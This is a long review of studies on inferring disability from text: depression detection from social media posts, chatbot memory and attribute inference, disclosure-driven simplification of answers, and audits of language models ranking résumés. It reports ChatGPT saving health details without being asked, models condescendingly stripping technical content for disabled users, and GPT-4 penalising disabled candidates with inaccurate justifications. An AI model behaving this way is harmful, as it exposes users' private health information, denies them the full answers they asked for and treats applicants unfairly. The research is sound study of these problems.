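Early attempts to detect depression from social media relied on people who had announced a diagnosis on Twitter or filled in a questionnaire. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used medical records instead. The researchers asked patients at an urban emergency department to share their medical files and past Facebook posts. Of the 683 patients in the analysis, 114 had a billing code for depression. The researchers matched each of them with five patients who had no such code, which made the share with depression about 16.7%, close to their estimate for the wider population. For each depressed patient and the five matches, they used only posts written before that patient's diagnosis was first recorded.

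Their model used the frequency of single words, two-word phrases and 200 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to occur together. It reached an AUC of 0.69. Age, sex and race alone gave 0.57, the length and frequency of posts 0.59, and posting times 0.54. Adding these to the language model hardly improved it.

To see how early posts could predict a diagnosis, the researchers took the 307 patients who had written at least 20 words in each of seven six-month periods. Posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. With a gap of three months between the posts and the diagnosis, the AUC fell to 0.62, which is better than chance but too weak to predict much about any one patient.

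The strongest signals were words about illness, such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery", followed by "I", "me" and "my". Patients who later received a diagnosis also wrote more about sadness and loneliness ("miss", "lost", "alone") and crying, and used more hostile language ("hate", "ugh"). Psychologists had already linked frequent use of "I" to depression and usually interpreted it as a sign of self-preoccupation. The medical words are harder to interpret. Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that people with depression visit emergency departments more often, and a person who sees more doctors has more chances to receive a diagnosis.

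The researchers say the model is about as accurate as the screening questionnaires doctors use. However, the questionnaire results came from 1,551 elderly people in another study, so the comparison is only rough.

### Markers that depend on race

Six years later, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether such signals hold for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. Each participant shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression severity. White participants with more severe depression wrote "I" more often. Black participants showed no such relationship, and used "I" more often overall. A model that treats the word as a warning sign would therefore tend to raise the scores of Black users whether or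 not they were depressed.

The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts and tested both models on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model trained on posts by | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

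A correlation of 0.392 accounts for about 15% of the differences in severity between people, and one of 0.132 for less than 2%. The model trained on Black users' posts did no better for Black users than the other model, although training on data from the poorly served group is the usual remedy for this kind of gap. Replacing word counts with BERT, a neural network that represents words in context, produced the same pattern with slightly worse results.

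Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's written language, or that it may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. Rai, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Today, the university's news site, that the models might need more data, or that stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression online. Dialect could also play a part. One of the topics that correlated with depression only in White users included "i'ma", a contraction common in African American English. For someone who uses it every day, the word is unlikely to indicate mood.

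### Newer language models

Researchers now use large language models for this work. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models small enough to run on affordable local hardware with models that earlier researchers had trained specially for the task. The nine models have between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The comparison uses DepressionEmo, a collection of posts labelled with emotions linked to depression. The paper then applies the method to 469,692 Reddit posts from 2024 and 2025 to chart emotions and levels of risk over time.

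The benchmark tests how well a system identifies the emotions in a post, and people who are not ill also write sad posts, so its scores cannot be compared with the AUC of 0.69, which measured agreement with medical records. The paper presents its system as an aid to large-scale monitoring and triage, not as a replacement for clinical assessment. The most important change for disability inference may be that it has become easier. Eichstaedt and colleagues needed hundreds of patients' files to build a classifier, whereas anyone with a capable language model can now ask it whether a stranger's posts suggest depression.

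Other researchers use conversations instead of social media posts. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes training language models to estimate the severity of depression from what people write to a mental-health chatbot. People tend to talk about their symptoms there, so success with such chats would not show that a model can do the same with the holiday photos and jokes people post on social media.

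### Why accuracy falls outside the training group

Labels taken from people's own statements, like those in the Bing studies, leave out anyone who doesn't mention their diagnosis. Doctors often miss depression, so in the 2018 study some patients whose medical records had no depression code were probably depressed, and the model partly learned to predict who gets diagnosed. The PHQ-9 avoids both problems, but it relies on people's ratings of their own symptoms, so it establishes less than a clinical interview would.

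Posting habits also differ between platforms. Earlier research found that depressed people were more likely to tweet at night, but posting times were almost useless for identifying depression among the Facebook patients. Rai and colleagues caution that their results may apply only to written posts on social media.

Some people also write about an illness they do not have. A nurse, a novelist, a grieving parent or a fan quoting sad lyrics may all use the vocabulary of depression. The Parkinson's researchers could use searches about a husband's illness as a comparison group because the wording made clear who was ill, but posts are often less clear. Modern language models should be much better than word counts at distinguishing "my sister is depressed" from "I am depressed". But the text alone cannot show whether a first-person account is true, exaggerated or out of date.

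### From a group to one person

A model with an AUC of 0.69 that wrongly flags 10% of people without depression will catch about 28% of those with it, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Among 1,000 people like those in the 2018 study, it would flag 47 of the 167 with a diagnosis, miss the other 120, and wrongly flag 83 of the 833 without one. About 36% of its flags would be correct.

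To justify a decision about one person, someone would first have to test the model against clinical interviews with people like her on the same platform, and publish the error rates for each group. A clinician would then have to assess anyone the model flagged. Eichstaedt and colleagues propose using their model to flag patients for such an assessment, as the first of several steps and only for patients who consent. They add that running such an algorithm may turn ordinary posts into protected health information. In Medical Xpress' *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024), Rai says that such models "are not able to diagnose mental health disorders".

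An employer could not tell even from a confirmed diagnosis whether an applicant can do the job, but an insurer could profit from much weaker evidence.

None of these studies documents an employer, school or insurer using posts to infer a disability and then acting on the result. Belanger reports that many screen-reader users fear a company could record their screen-reader use alongside a job application. Schools monitor pupils' messages for signs of distress, but flagging a message is different from concluding that its author has a disability. In the documented cases of companies acting on detected assistive technology, Amazon and Facebook hid features from the people using it. Blind users discovered this because the buttons reappeared when they turned VoiceOver off. A rejected applicant cannot run a similar test, so the lack of known cases in hiring is only weak evidence that there are none.

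## Chatbots that remember or guess a user's disability

People may have to mention a disability to a chatbot to get a usable answer, whereas they can use social media for years without mentioning it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some named a condition, including one who told ChatGPT about a spinal cord injury. Others implied one by asking, for example, for outings that a wheelchair user could manage. Both count as disclosure because the user decides what to say.

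Other information ends up in a chatbot's records without the user deciding to put it there. A memory feature saves notes from one conversation for use in later ones, often without being asked. A language model can also infer a trait from what someone writes about other subjects. One blind participant, who uses ChatGPT to process transcripts about blindness, could not recall ever telling it directly that they were blind and said, "I think it picked up on it from all my content". Only the second of these is strictly disability inference, but a saved note can cause many of the same problems.

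### What a model can work out from text

Language models can infer personal traits without special training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had nine models guess eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments, including age, income and place of birth. The models' first guesses were correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. From a remark about waiting to make a "hook turn", GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Software that strips identifying details from text did not prevent such guesses. However, the researchers determined the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, and health was not among the eight attributes.

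Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had one model play each person in a conversation with a second model acting as a supportive chatbot. They then gave GPT-5.4 the transcripts and asked it to infer 21 attributes of each person. It gave an answer about mental-health conditions in 234 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 94.9% of those.

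Real users would probably reveal less than the simulated ones did. The simulated users revealed a mental-health condition in 97.5% of conversations, compared with 57.5% of real counselling transcripts, even though they were instructed to treat personal information as private. The accuracy figure also combines conditions that the simulated user named with those the model deduced. GPT-5.4 inferred a physical health condition in only one conversation, so the study offers almost no evidence about physical disability.

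A mention of disability can also prompt guesses about unrelated traits. Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, showed eight models a single question and told them to pick the writer's gender, income level, education and so on. When the question mentioned a disability, Qwen's largest model gave a definite answer 97% of the time, although nothing in the question justified one. Microsoft's Phi 4 did so 13% of the time. The models generally assumed that the writer of a neutral question was a man, but when the question mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder, the largest Llama model chose "male" 15.3% of the time. Because the models were told to guess, these results show associations learned in training, which may matter when a model ranks job applicants, but they do not show that chatbots build such profiles unprompted.

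### What ChatGPT saved about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the memories ChatGPT had saved for its users. They recruited 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested copies of their data under European privacy law and donated their chat histories. These histories include the short note ChatGPT sends to a built-in tool each time it saves a memory. The researchers found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 users. One, in Italian, recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis.

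Only 84 of the notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. Dash and colleagues may have missed some requests, because they searched for trigger words and the ones they list are English, while 30 of the 65 users mainly used other languages. But even if they missed two requests for every one they found, ChatGPT would still have created 88% of the notes without being asked.

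Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of users, or about 23 people if that percentage is of users who had any notes. According to OpenAI's help page, which the researchers checked in January 2026, the company trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. The finding is hard to reconcile with that statement, though the 35% figure is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the notes into categories, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time in a check of 100 notes. Health information also covers much more than disability.

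GPT-4o judged that 77% of the notes directly stated or paraphrased what people had written, 14% were logically inferred from it, and 9% were weakly supported or unsupported. One user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got a note saying they liked Nirvana. Similarly, a user who asks about wheelchair ramps for a visiting friend could get a note saying they need ramps themselves.

### When a disclosure leaves its setting

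The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how saving a remark can violate privacy even if the remark was never secret. The theory describes any flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the principle under which it is shared, such as confidentiality. A flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting where the person shared the information. A patient who tells her doctor about a seizure expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer. A chatbot's memory changes the principle, because something the user said for one task becomes available in every later conversation.

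Taheri and colleagues found that people usually disclosed a need without naming their condition. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six of the 12 participants first described an instruction they had given it. A blind participant asks for text without stray asterisks because they use a screen reader, and thinks this reveals little about them personally, although mentioning a screen reader strongly suggests blindness. Another had told ChatGPT about their wheelchair but not the condition behind it, and had not named the condition to an employer in more than five years either. Participants tended to name a diagnosis when they had a medical question or expected the name to save them a long explanation.

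The participants also differed over whom they thought they were talking to. Six found it easier to tell an assistant than a person, mainly because an assistant does not judge them. One of the six had told ride-hailing drivers about their blindness, and the drivers had then cancelled. Three others thought mainly of the company that stores the messages, and told the assistant less than they would tell someone they trusted. Taheri and colleagues conclude that the two groups had similar norms but applied them to different recipients. They cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that is consistent with this. In the survey, 60% of respondents said they would rather have an AI tool than a human read them sensitive documents, if the tool neither kept nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would still choose the tool if a technology company received the images.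 The interviews alone are weaker evidence, because two of the three people who focused on the company were among the lightest users.

One participant wondered whether the company behind an assistant had read their chats before quickly rejecting their internship application. The study documents no case of a company using chats this way.

Seven participants welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining themselves again, which matters a great deal to people who type slowly. But assistants also used remembered details in the wrong context. After one participant mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, the assistant began ending its reminders to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. Another participant, who researches questions for clients, found that the assistant had started to treat a client's details as the participant's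 own. A third assistant rejected a restaurant that a participant was considering for dinner with a friend because it didn't suit the diet the participant had discussed elsewhere.

Assistants did not always use saved facts sensibly. One participant had described their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet, but when they later felt unwell, the assistant suggested getting up for a walk. Another participant, who cannot stand, was warned not to stand up too quickly. These accounts rely on what a small group of people, most of them experienced with technology, noticed and remembered. They would have missed any saved note that never showed up in an answer.

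### Less technical answers

A disclosure may also change how well a chatbot answers questions unrelated to disability. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Am Not a Kiddo!* on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: GPT-OSS, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Gemma. Many of the 500 questions, 50 in each of ten subjects, call for a proof or derivation. Each model answered every question once with no mention of disability and once with each of 26 disclosures, which produced 65,000 pairs of answers. Ten disclosures were short statements placed before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." In the other 16, the user first asked for help with a practical problem, such as setting up a screen reader for computer code, and then asked the question in the same conversation.

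The researchers scored each pair of answers with two indices that run from 0 to 1. One measures lost content, giving most weight to missing mathematical notation, followed by technical sentences with no close match in the second answer, missing specialist terms, and fewer words such as "therefore". The other, the Infantilization Bias Index, combines that score (60%) with a score for changes in tone (40%), such as more analogies, phrases like "simply put", and unrequested offers to adjust the level. The average was 0.340 for lost content and 0.229 for the combined index, though neither number is a percentage of knowledge lost. Tone changed little, averaging 0.062.

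| Subject | Lost content | Combined index |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.532 | 0.348 |
| Mathematics | 0.480 | 0.314 |
| Art | 0.403 | 0.288 |
| Law | 0.331 | 0.205 |
| Medicine | 0.208 | 0.126 |

In one extreme, high-scoring pair of responses, a model derived the Black–Scholes equation, a formula for pricing financial options, step by step when the user had disclosed no disability. When the user had earlier asked about a screen reader, the model left out every equation, compared options to insurance, and offered to go through the mathematics if the user wished, although the user had not asked for a simpler answer. In a medical example with almost no loss, a person who codes by voice received an explanation of blood-pressure drugs as technical as the one given without a disclosure.

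The averages are harder to interpret than the examples. The index of lost content counts only losses, so differences between two answers can raise the score but never push it below zero. Because language models choose words partly at random, a model that answered the same question twice with no disability mentioned would probably show some "loss" the second time too. Upadhyay and colleagues do not report that baseline, so an unknown part of the 0.340 is ordinary variation, and an average reliably above zero is weak evidence that mentioning a disability removes content. Their figures for missing technical sentences also conflict, because the overall average is 0.695 but the ten subject averages have a mean of about 0.43.

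Measures that could have shown a change in either direction give better evidence. After a disclosure, answers scored 0.86 of a school grade lower on a standard readability formula, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 1.21. The researchers also showed pairs of answers to 100 students and professionals without revealing which followed a disclosure. Asked which gave better access to the knowledge they wanted, the raters chose the answer given without a disclosure in 82.4% of trials and the other in 3.6%. Random variation would not produce so large a difference, so the effect looks real, but its size remains uncertain.

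Upadhyay and colleagues observed larger losses when the disability came up earlier in the conversation than when the user stated it just before the question. They give no figure for the difference in the main experiment. In a side test of commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the disability had come up earlier in the conversation in 20 of the 30 worst cases, although the test used equal numbers of both kinds of disclosure. The researchers had chosen the questions for this test because the open-weight models did badly on them. The comparison also lacks a control for the effect of having any earlier conversation. The answers without a disclosure came from new conversations, and an earlier exchange unrelated to disability might also make the next answer more casual.

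The researchers did not examine the training data or the models' internal workings, so they could only guess why the answers changed. They suggest that models may have learned to associate disability with the plain language of accessibility guides, that human raters may have rewarded gentle, simple replies during training, or that the training data may have included too few technical texts by openly disabled experts.

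### Whether users want an adapted answer

Users may want some of these changes. A blind person whose screen reader handles symbols badly might prefer words to equations, and missing notation accounted for most of the measured loss in Physics. When the score excludes notation, Physics falls from first to seventh among subjects ranked by loss, though Mathematics and Art still rank highest. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that screen readers can handle properly formatted mathematics, but this answers the objection only if the chat window delivers the mathematics in such a format.

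Autistic users disagree about advice that chatbots adapt to their autism. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), researchers showed autistic participants how models change their advice when a user discloses autism. Many liked the adapted answers because they were more specific and told them what to do. Others objected to stereotypes, such as the assumption that autistic people fear new things, or to being told to blend in when non-autistic users were told to stand out. Several had mixed views, and some admitted that the stereotypes were sometimes accurate.

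Chatbots can also adapt to a disability in the wrong way. When a question mentioned a disability, the models tested in *AccessEval* (2025) gave vaguer answers with more errors, and sometimes recommended screen readers to people with hearing impairments.

If a wheelchair user asks for a graduate-level derivation, simplifying the answer because of her wheelchair doesn't help her, and she has to ask again to get what another user would have received the first time. There is much stronger reason for a chatbot to adapt its answers when users state a preference along with their disability. Three of the 26 disclosures came close to this, including one from a user with attention difficulties who wanted a project broken into small steps. But that user wanted help with starting a project, and may still want a full answer about physics.

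### The controls people ask for

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users review, change and delete saved memories. Some interviewees also used temporary chats, wrote their access needs into standing instructions, or kept separate accounts for work and personal matters. One uses ChatGPT without an account and explains their needs again each time. These methods take effort and some technical knowledge, and one participant complained that the memory settings take several clicks to reach.

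Eight people discussed a button on each message for choosing whether to save it, and four rejected the idea. One explained that they could not say in advance when a fact would become relevant. All five who discussed a visible record of stored information liked it. Others wanted memories that expire when a project ends, a limit on who can open the account, or processing only on their own device. One wanted the assistant to mention when it used something they had said before, and why. Taheri and colleagues add that a system that infers a disability should show the user its conclusion so they can confirm, correct or delete it.

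Dash and colleagues trained models to warn users what a question reveals about them and suggest a less personal version before the message reaches the company. For instance, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. Two researchers checked the results for about 36 questions. They judged nearly all the new versions more private and found that around nine in ten still produced a useful answer. The method works best when the answer would be the same for everyone. A wheelchair user looking for a restaurant without steps can avoid mentioning the wheelchair, but still has to ask for step-free access, which can itself suggest a disability.

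## Language models ranking résumés that mention a disability

By 2023, recruiters could find online guides to summarising and ranking résumés with ChatGPT. Job applicants seldom learn how software ranked them. To find out how language models treat disabled applicants, researchers adapted the audit study, an experiment that varies one trait in otherwise matched applications and compares the decisions. In a traditional audit study, researchers send the applications to real employers, who rarely explain their choices. With a chatbot, they can repeat the same comparison many times and get reasons each time.

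### One CV with and without four items

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues ran the first audit of this kind for disability. They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

The researchers started from the real seven-page CV of one team member, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and a real vacancy for a student researcher at a large software company. The student had already passed a recruiter's first screen for that job. One version of the CV omitted everything related to disability. Six others each added four items: a place among the finalists for a leadership award, a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel, and membership of a national student association. In five of these versions each item named a specific condition, as in "National Association of Deaf Students",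 and in the sixth the items mentioned only "disability".

The researchers told GPT-4 that it was an experienced hiring manager, asked it to rank the plain CV and an enhanced one for the job, and asked for the pros and cons of each candidate. They ran each comparison ten times, then repeated the whole experiment with a version of GPT-4 that had standing instructions to avoid ableism. Because an enhanced CV contained everything in the plain one plus four achievements, they argued that an unbiased system should always rank it first.

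| Condition named in the four items | Enhanced CV first, out of 10 | With instructions against ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total, out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The paper's text gives the totals as 15 and 37 out of 70, but 70 includes ten trials that had no enhanced CV. In those trials, GPT-4 compared two identical copies of the plain CV. It called them a tie seven times and ranked one copy higher three times, once while acknowledging that they were identical. The researchers therefore looked for conditions in which the plain CV ranked higher clearly more often than three times in ten. They found this for autism, deafness, depression and cerebral palsy, but not for blindness or disability in general.

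GPT-4 might also have marked down any CV with extra items that were not technical. To test this, in the spring of 2024 the researchers replaced the four items with ones that mentioned athletics, the city of Seattle, or no group at all. The longer CV came first six times out of ten with athletics, seven with Seattle and ten with no group. Some of the other trials were ties, which never occurred in the disability comparisons. The check is imperfect because GPT-4 had changed in the meantime, but it suggests that extra items did not usually hurt a candidate. The five wins out of ten for blindness are also hardly different from the six for athletics.

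The evidence of bias is therefore good for four conditions, but only for this CV and this job. All 60 trials used one person's record and one vacancy, so they show how consistently GPT-4 treated that applicant but not how it would have ranked a nurse or a lorry driver.

### The reasons GPT-4 gave

GPT-4 focused on the added items in its explanations. It mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) 290 times when discussing enhanced CVs and 113 times when discussing plain ones, although enhanced CVs listed three DEI items and plain ones listed two. The word "research" appeared 493 times for enhanced CVs and 664 times for plain ones, even though both listed the same research.

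Some explanations were plainly wrong. According to one, the autism CV put less emphasis on leadership, though it listed an extra leadership award. According to another, the candidate's research centred on "AI for cerebral palsy", though none of the four items added to the CV concerned research. According to a third, a focus on "DEI and personal challenges" might detract from the technical core of the job. The word "commendable" appeared 30 times for enhanced CVs, usually just before a criticism, and never for plain ones.

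Glazko and colleagues treat these explanations as a rare view of reasoning that human employers keep to themselves. However, GPT-4 wrote the pros and cons after ranking the CVs, so they may justify a choice that had other causes. The researchers also noticed that the explanations never mentioned the cost of employing a disabled person, a common worry among employers in earlier research. They suggest that people seldom put that worry in writing, so a model trained on written text would not repeat it.

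It is also unclear from the explanations whether GPT-4 penalised disability or advocacy. A recruiter for a technical job might discount any campaigning, and neither the athletics comparison nor the Seattle one tests for that. An award for environmental activism would have been a better comparison. The blindness CV won five of its ten trials and the autism CV won none of its ten, although their items were nearly the same except for the condition named. This is some evidence against the advocacy explanation, but it is only suggestive with so few trials.

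### What an award or a membership reveals

Few applicants state on a résumé that they are disabled. Glazko and colleagues chose awards and memberships because such indirect references are more common. A scholarship reserved for deaf students is strong evidence that its holder is deaf, but a hearing interpreter or a deaf person's sister might join an association for deaf people or speak on a panel about deafness.

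Listing a disability-related award on a résumé falls between disclosing a disability and having one inferred. The applicant chooses to mention the award, perhaps only to show merit, and the reader infers that she is disabled. If an employer wrongly concludes that a hearing member of an association for deaf people is deaf and rejects her for it, the "regarded as" ground in the ADA may cover her.

Applicants can leave out awards and other items that mention a disability, and some of the researchers had been advised to do so themselves. Because names seldom reveal a disability, leaving these items out can hide disability more easily than ethnicity. But it also removes the achievement from the résumé, while other candidates can still list equivalent awards. Renaming an award to remove the mention of disability could count as résumé fraud. It could also make the award look more prestigious than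 it is, because a prize open to everyone has more competitors.

Omitting the items, as a cautious applicant would, also weakens the experiment because the two CVs then differ in both merit and disability. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner design for race and gender. Its candidates had equal qualifications, and each could hold an equivalent award from an association for their own group. A similar test for disability would compare a leadership award for deaf students with one for, say, students from rural areas.

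### Instructions as a remedy

In the second half of their experiment, Glazko and colleagues used OpenAI's tool for making custom versions of ChatGPT to request one that would avoid ableism, follow principles of disability justice and show a commitment to DEI. The tool turned this request into a paragraph of instructions. This did not change the model's parameters, although the researchers call it training.

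The enhanced CV then came first in 37 of 60 trials instead of 15. The improvement was large for deafness and for disability in general. There was none for depression, and for the other conditions it was too small to establish with ten trials each. Glazko and colleagues ask readers not to report the improvement without also reporting where it failed. The new total is still only a little above the 30 wins expected by chance, and far below the 60 they consider correct.

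The instructions also told the model to advocate for "equitable and inclusive hiring practices". A model might follow them by ignoring disability or by giving extra credit for it. The experiment cannot distinguish these two responses because the CV that mentioned disability was never the weaker one. A comparison in which the CV that didn't mention disability was clearly better would have shown whether the instructions made the model less accurate.

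*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments on race and gender that give further reason for caution. In one, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job, and the remaining bias favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. In the other, fairness instructions hid a model's bias only on the surface. An employer who adds a sentence about ableism to a prompt would therefore need to test it on its own vacancies, separately for each condition, because an average across conditions would have concealed the result for depression.

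### "I do not want to answer"

Many large employers ask applicants whether they have a disability, usually on a form separate from the CV, and let them decline to answer. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested what happens when a language model is given the answer. They used GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They chose 16 occupations, from cashier to software developer, in fields where employment rates for disabled and non-disabled people differ by less than 2%.

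In each trial, the model saw three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One had reported a current or past disability, another had reported never having had one, and the third had chosen not to answer. The prompt said that the candidates had similar qualifications and told the model to pick one candidate. The candidates appeared in random order, and the results were averaged over three wordings of the prompt, with about 102,000 samples in all.

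All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often, and the results were unbalanced for every occupation. Candidates who declined to answer the disability question were also at a disadvantage. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose them more often than candidates who reported a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. Mistral's explanation for one choice included the claim that the answer "no" suggested the candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations".

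These results show the direction of the models' preference but little about its strength. The candidates differed only in their answer about disability, and the prompt did not allow a tie, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every trial. With so many trials, a statistical test will detect a preference too small to matter when candidates' qualifications differ.

A preference that only breaks ties can still keep people from getting interviews. An employer with 300 applicants and ten interview slots will have many candidates with similar records near the cutoff, and software has to rank them somehow. Castleman and colleagues found that models often chose between equally qualified candidates even when the prompt allowed them to abstain. They did not test disability, but their result suggests that models can pick a winner without good grounds even when they aren't forced to choose.

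### Twenty-nine models and candidates who differ

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured how much disability counts when candidates also differ in other ways. They built 100 candidate profiles for each of 177 occupations, using US government data on the skills, education and experience that each job requires. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two genders, two races, and whether the candidate reported a disability. Each of 29 language models chose between two candidates 70,800 times. Twenty of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had received further training to follow instructions and human preferences. The other nine had been trained only to predict text.

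The researchers estimated the weight of each trait from the choices, using the equation

ln(P(i) / P(j)) = β·Δd + δ·Δx

Here P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities that the model picks candidate i or j. Δd is 1 if only candidate i reports a disability, −1 if only candidate j does, and 0 if both or neither do. Δx represents the differences in qualifications, gender, race and position on the page. For the 20 instruction-tuned models, β was −0.066, which means they chose disabled candidates about 6% less often than otherwise identical rivals, or roughly 48 times in 100 against the rivals' 52. Having half a year less education had about the same effect.

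Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, so an employer cannot use the average to predict what its own model will do. The penalty was about 7% for candidates with work experience and 11% for those with none. It was also larger in occupations where more disabled people work, at about 4% at the low end and 9% at the high end. Candidates without work experience already had much lower odds, and Glazko and colleagues point out that many disabled people have gaps in their qualifications because of earlier unequal treatment.

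Wang and colleagues compared these figures with 169 earlier audit studies, in which human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison suggests that replacing a biased employer with a language model could reduce discrimination against disabled applicants. But the two percentages measure different things, because an employer can reply to both applicants or to neither, whereas the models had to pick one of two. The résumés also said only that the candidate "reports a disability", without naming it, and GPT-4's results had varied greatly by condition. A model may also be more careful when a disability appears in a labelled block of demographic facts than when it is indicated by an award in the middle of a CV.

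Further training seems to have made the penalty worse. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this training, the penalty rose from about 3% to 8%, while advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold. The researchers looked for a cause in the published training data of one model family, Olmo 3. Among its 110,295 safety examples, 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender. This shortage is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is a correlation in one model family, and the researchers did not add the missing examples to see whether the penalty disappeared.

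GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already have successors, and the direction of bias can change between generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released over three years and found that racial bias in ranking résumés had reversed. The study did not test disability, but its finding is a strong reason not to assume that GPT-4's results hold for current models.

### Prejudice in polite language

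A model can write unfairly about an applicant whatever rank it gives her. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a total of 2,820 conversations between two imaginary hiring managers about a candidate. The candidate was a 35-year-old schoolteacher or software developer with five years of experience. Some candidates were blind or autistic, or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers also varied gender, nationality and caste.

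The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm. Five concern disability alone, such as doubting a person's competence or treating technology as a way to "fix" them. The other three, which can apply to any marginalised group, are calling people inspiring because of their identity, crediting them with extraordinary abilities, and valuing them mainly for diversity goals. Three of the researchers labelled sample conversations independently, and over three rounds their agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 then labelled the remaining conversations.

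At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% for the baseline candidate. The models credited autistic candidates with exceptional focus and questioned whether blind candidates could use the necessary tools. The three general kinds of harm became more common when the disabled candidate was also a woman or a Dalit, a member of a caste group that has long faced discrimination in India.

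The researchers then ran the conversations through widely used safety filters, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and Microsoft's content filter. The scores were close to zero, and none passed the threshold for flagging text. Such filters look for toxic or hateful language. A manager's remark that being blind would make a candidate "more cautious and detail-oriented" contains no insult or threat and sounds like praise, but it still assigns a trait to a person because of a disability. Phutane and colleagues also trained a small model on the labels GPT-5 had produced. Its judgements agreed fairly well with the researchers' own labels on conversations it had not been trained on, which shows that software can learn to recognise this kind of language if someone defines it first.

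The 99.7% figure partly reflects the prompt and the labelling rules. The prompt gave the models little to discuss except the candidate's job, experience and disability, so the managers talked about the disability. The labelling rules were also broad. They counted a harm as present even if one manager argued against the other's prejudice, and their examples of harm include the remark that with the right tools disabled people can be as productive as anyone else. A question about screen readers might be prejudice, or a first step towards an accommodation. The baseline is high for a similar reason, since some models remarked that a candidate with no disability would cost less to accommodate. The study shows that the models readily produce stereotypes when a prompt makes disability prominent. It examined the language of the conversations, so it does not show how often a disabled candidate would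 lose a job.

### From experiments to employers' systems

These experiments come closest to a recruiter pasting résumés into a chatbot. Glazko and colleagues based their prompts on guides written for recruiters and used the ordinary web version of GPT-4. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use general-purpose models in a similar way, but note that reliable statistics are scarce.

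Larger employers often use hiring systems with several parts. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how one company may supply the software that extracts facts from a résumé, another the ranking model, and the employer the cutoff. The extraction software may show no bias when tested alone, yet contribute to discrimination when a particular ranking model uses its output. It can also prevent some discrimination. If it keeps only job titles, dates and skills, the ranking model never receives an award for deaf students and cannot penalise it, although it may still penalise a gap in employment.

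A disability answer on a separate form can affect the model's ranking only if the employer passes it to the model, and Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment does not show that any employer does. The experiments also do not show what a human recruiter would do with the ranking. A recruiter could notice that the model gave no credit for an award and correct this, but Glazko and colleagues cite research finding that even experienced recruiters who distrusted such software tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations.

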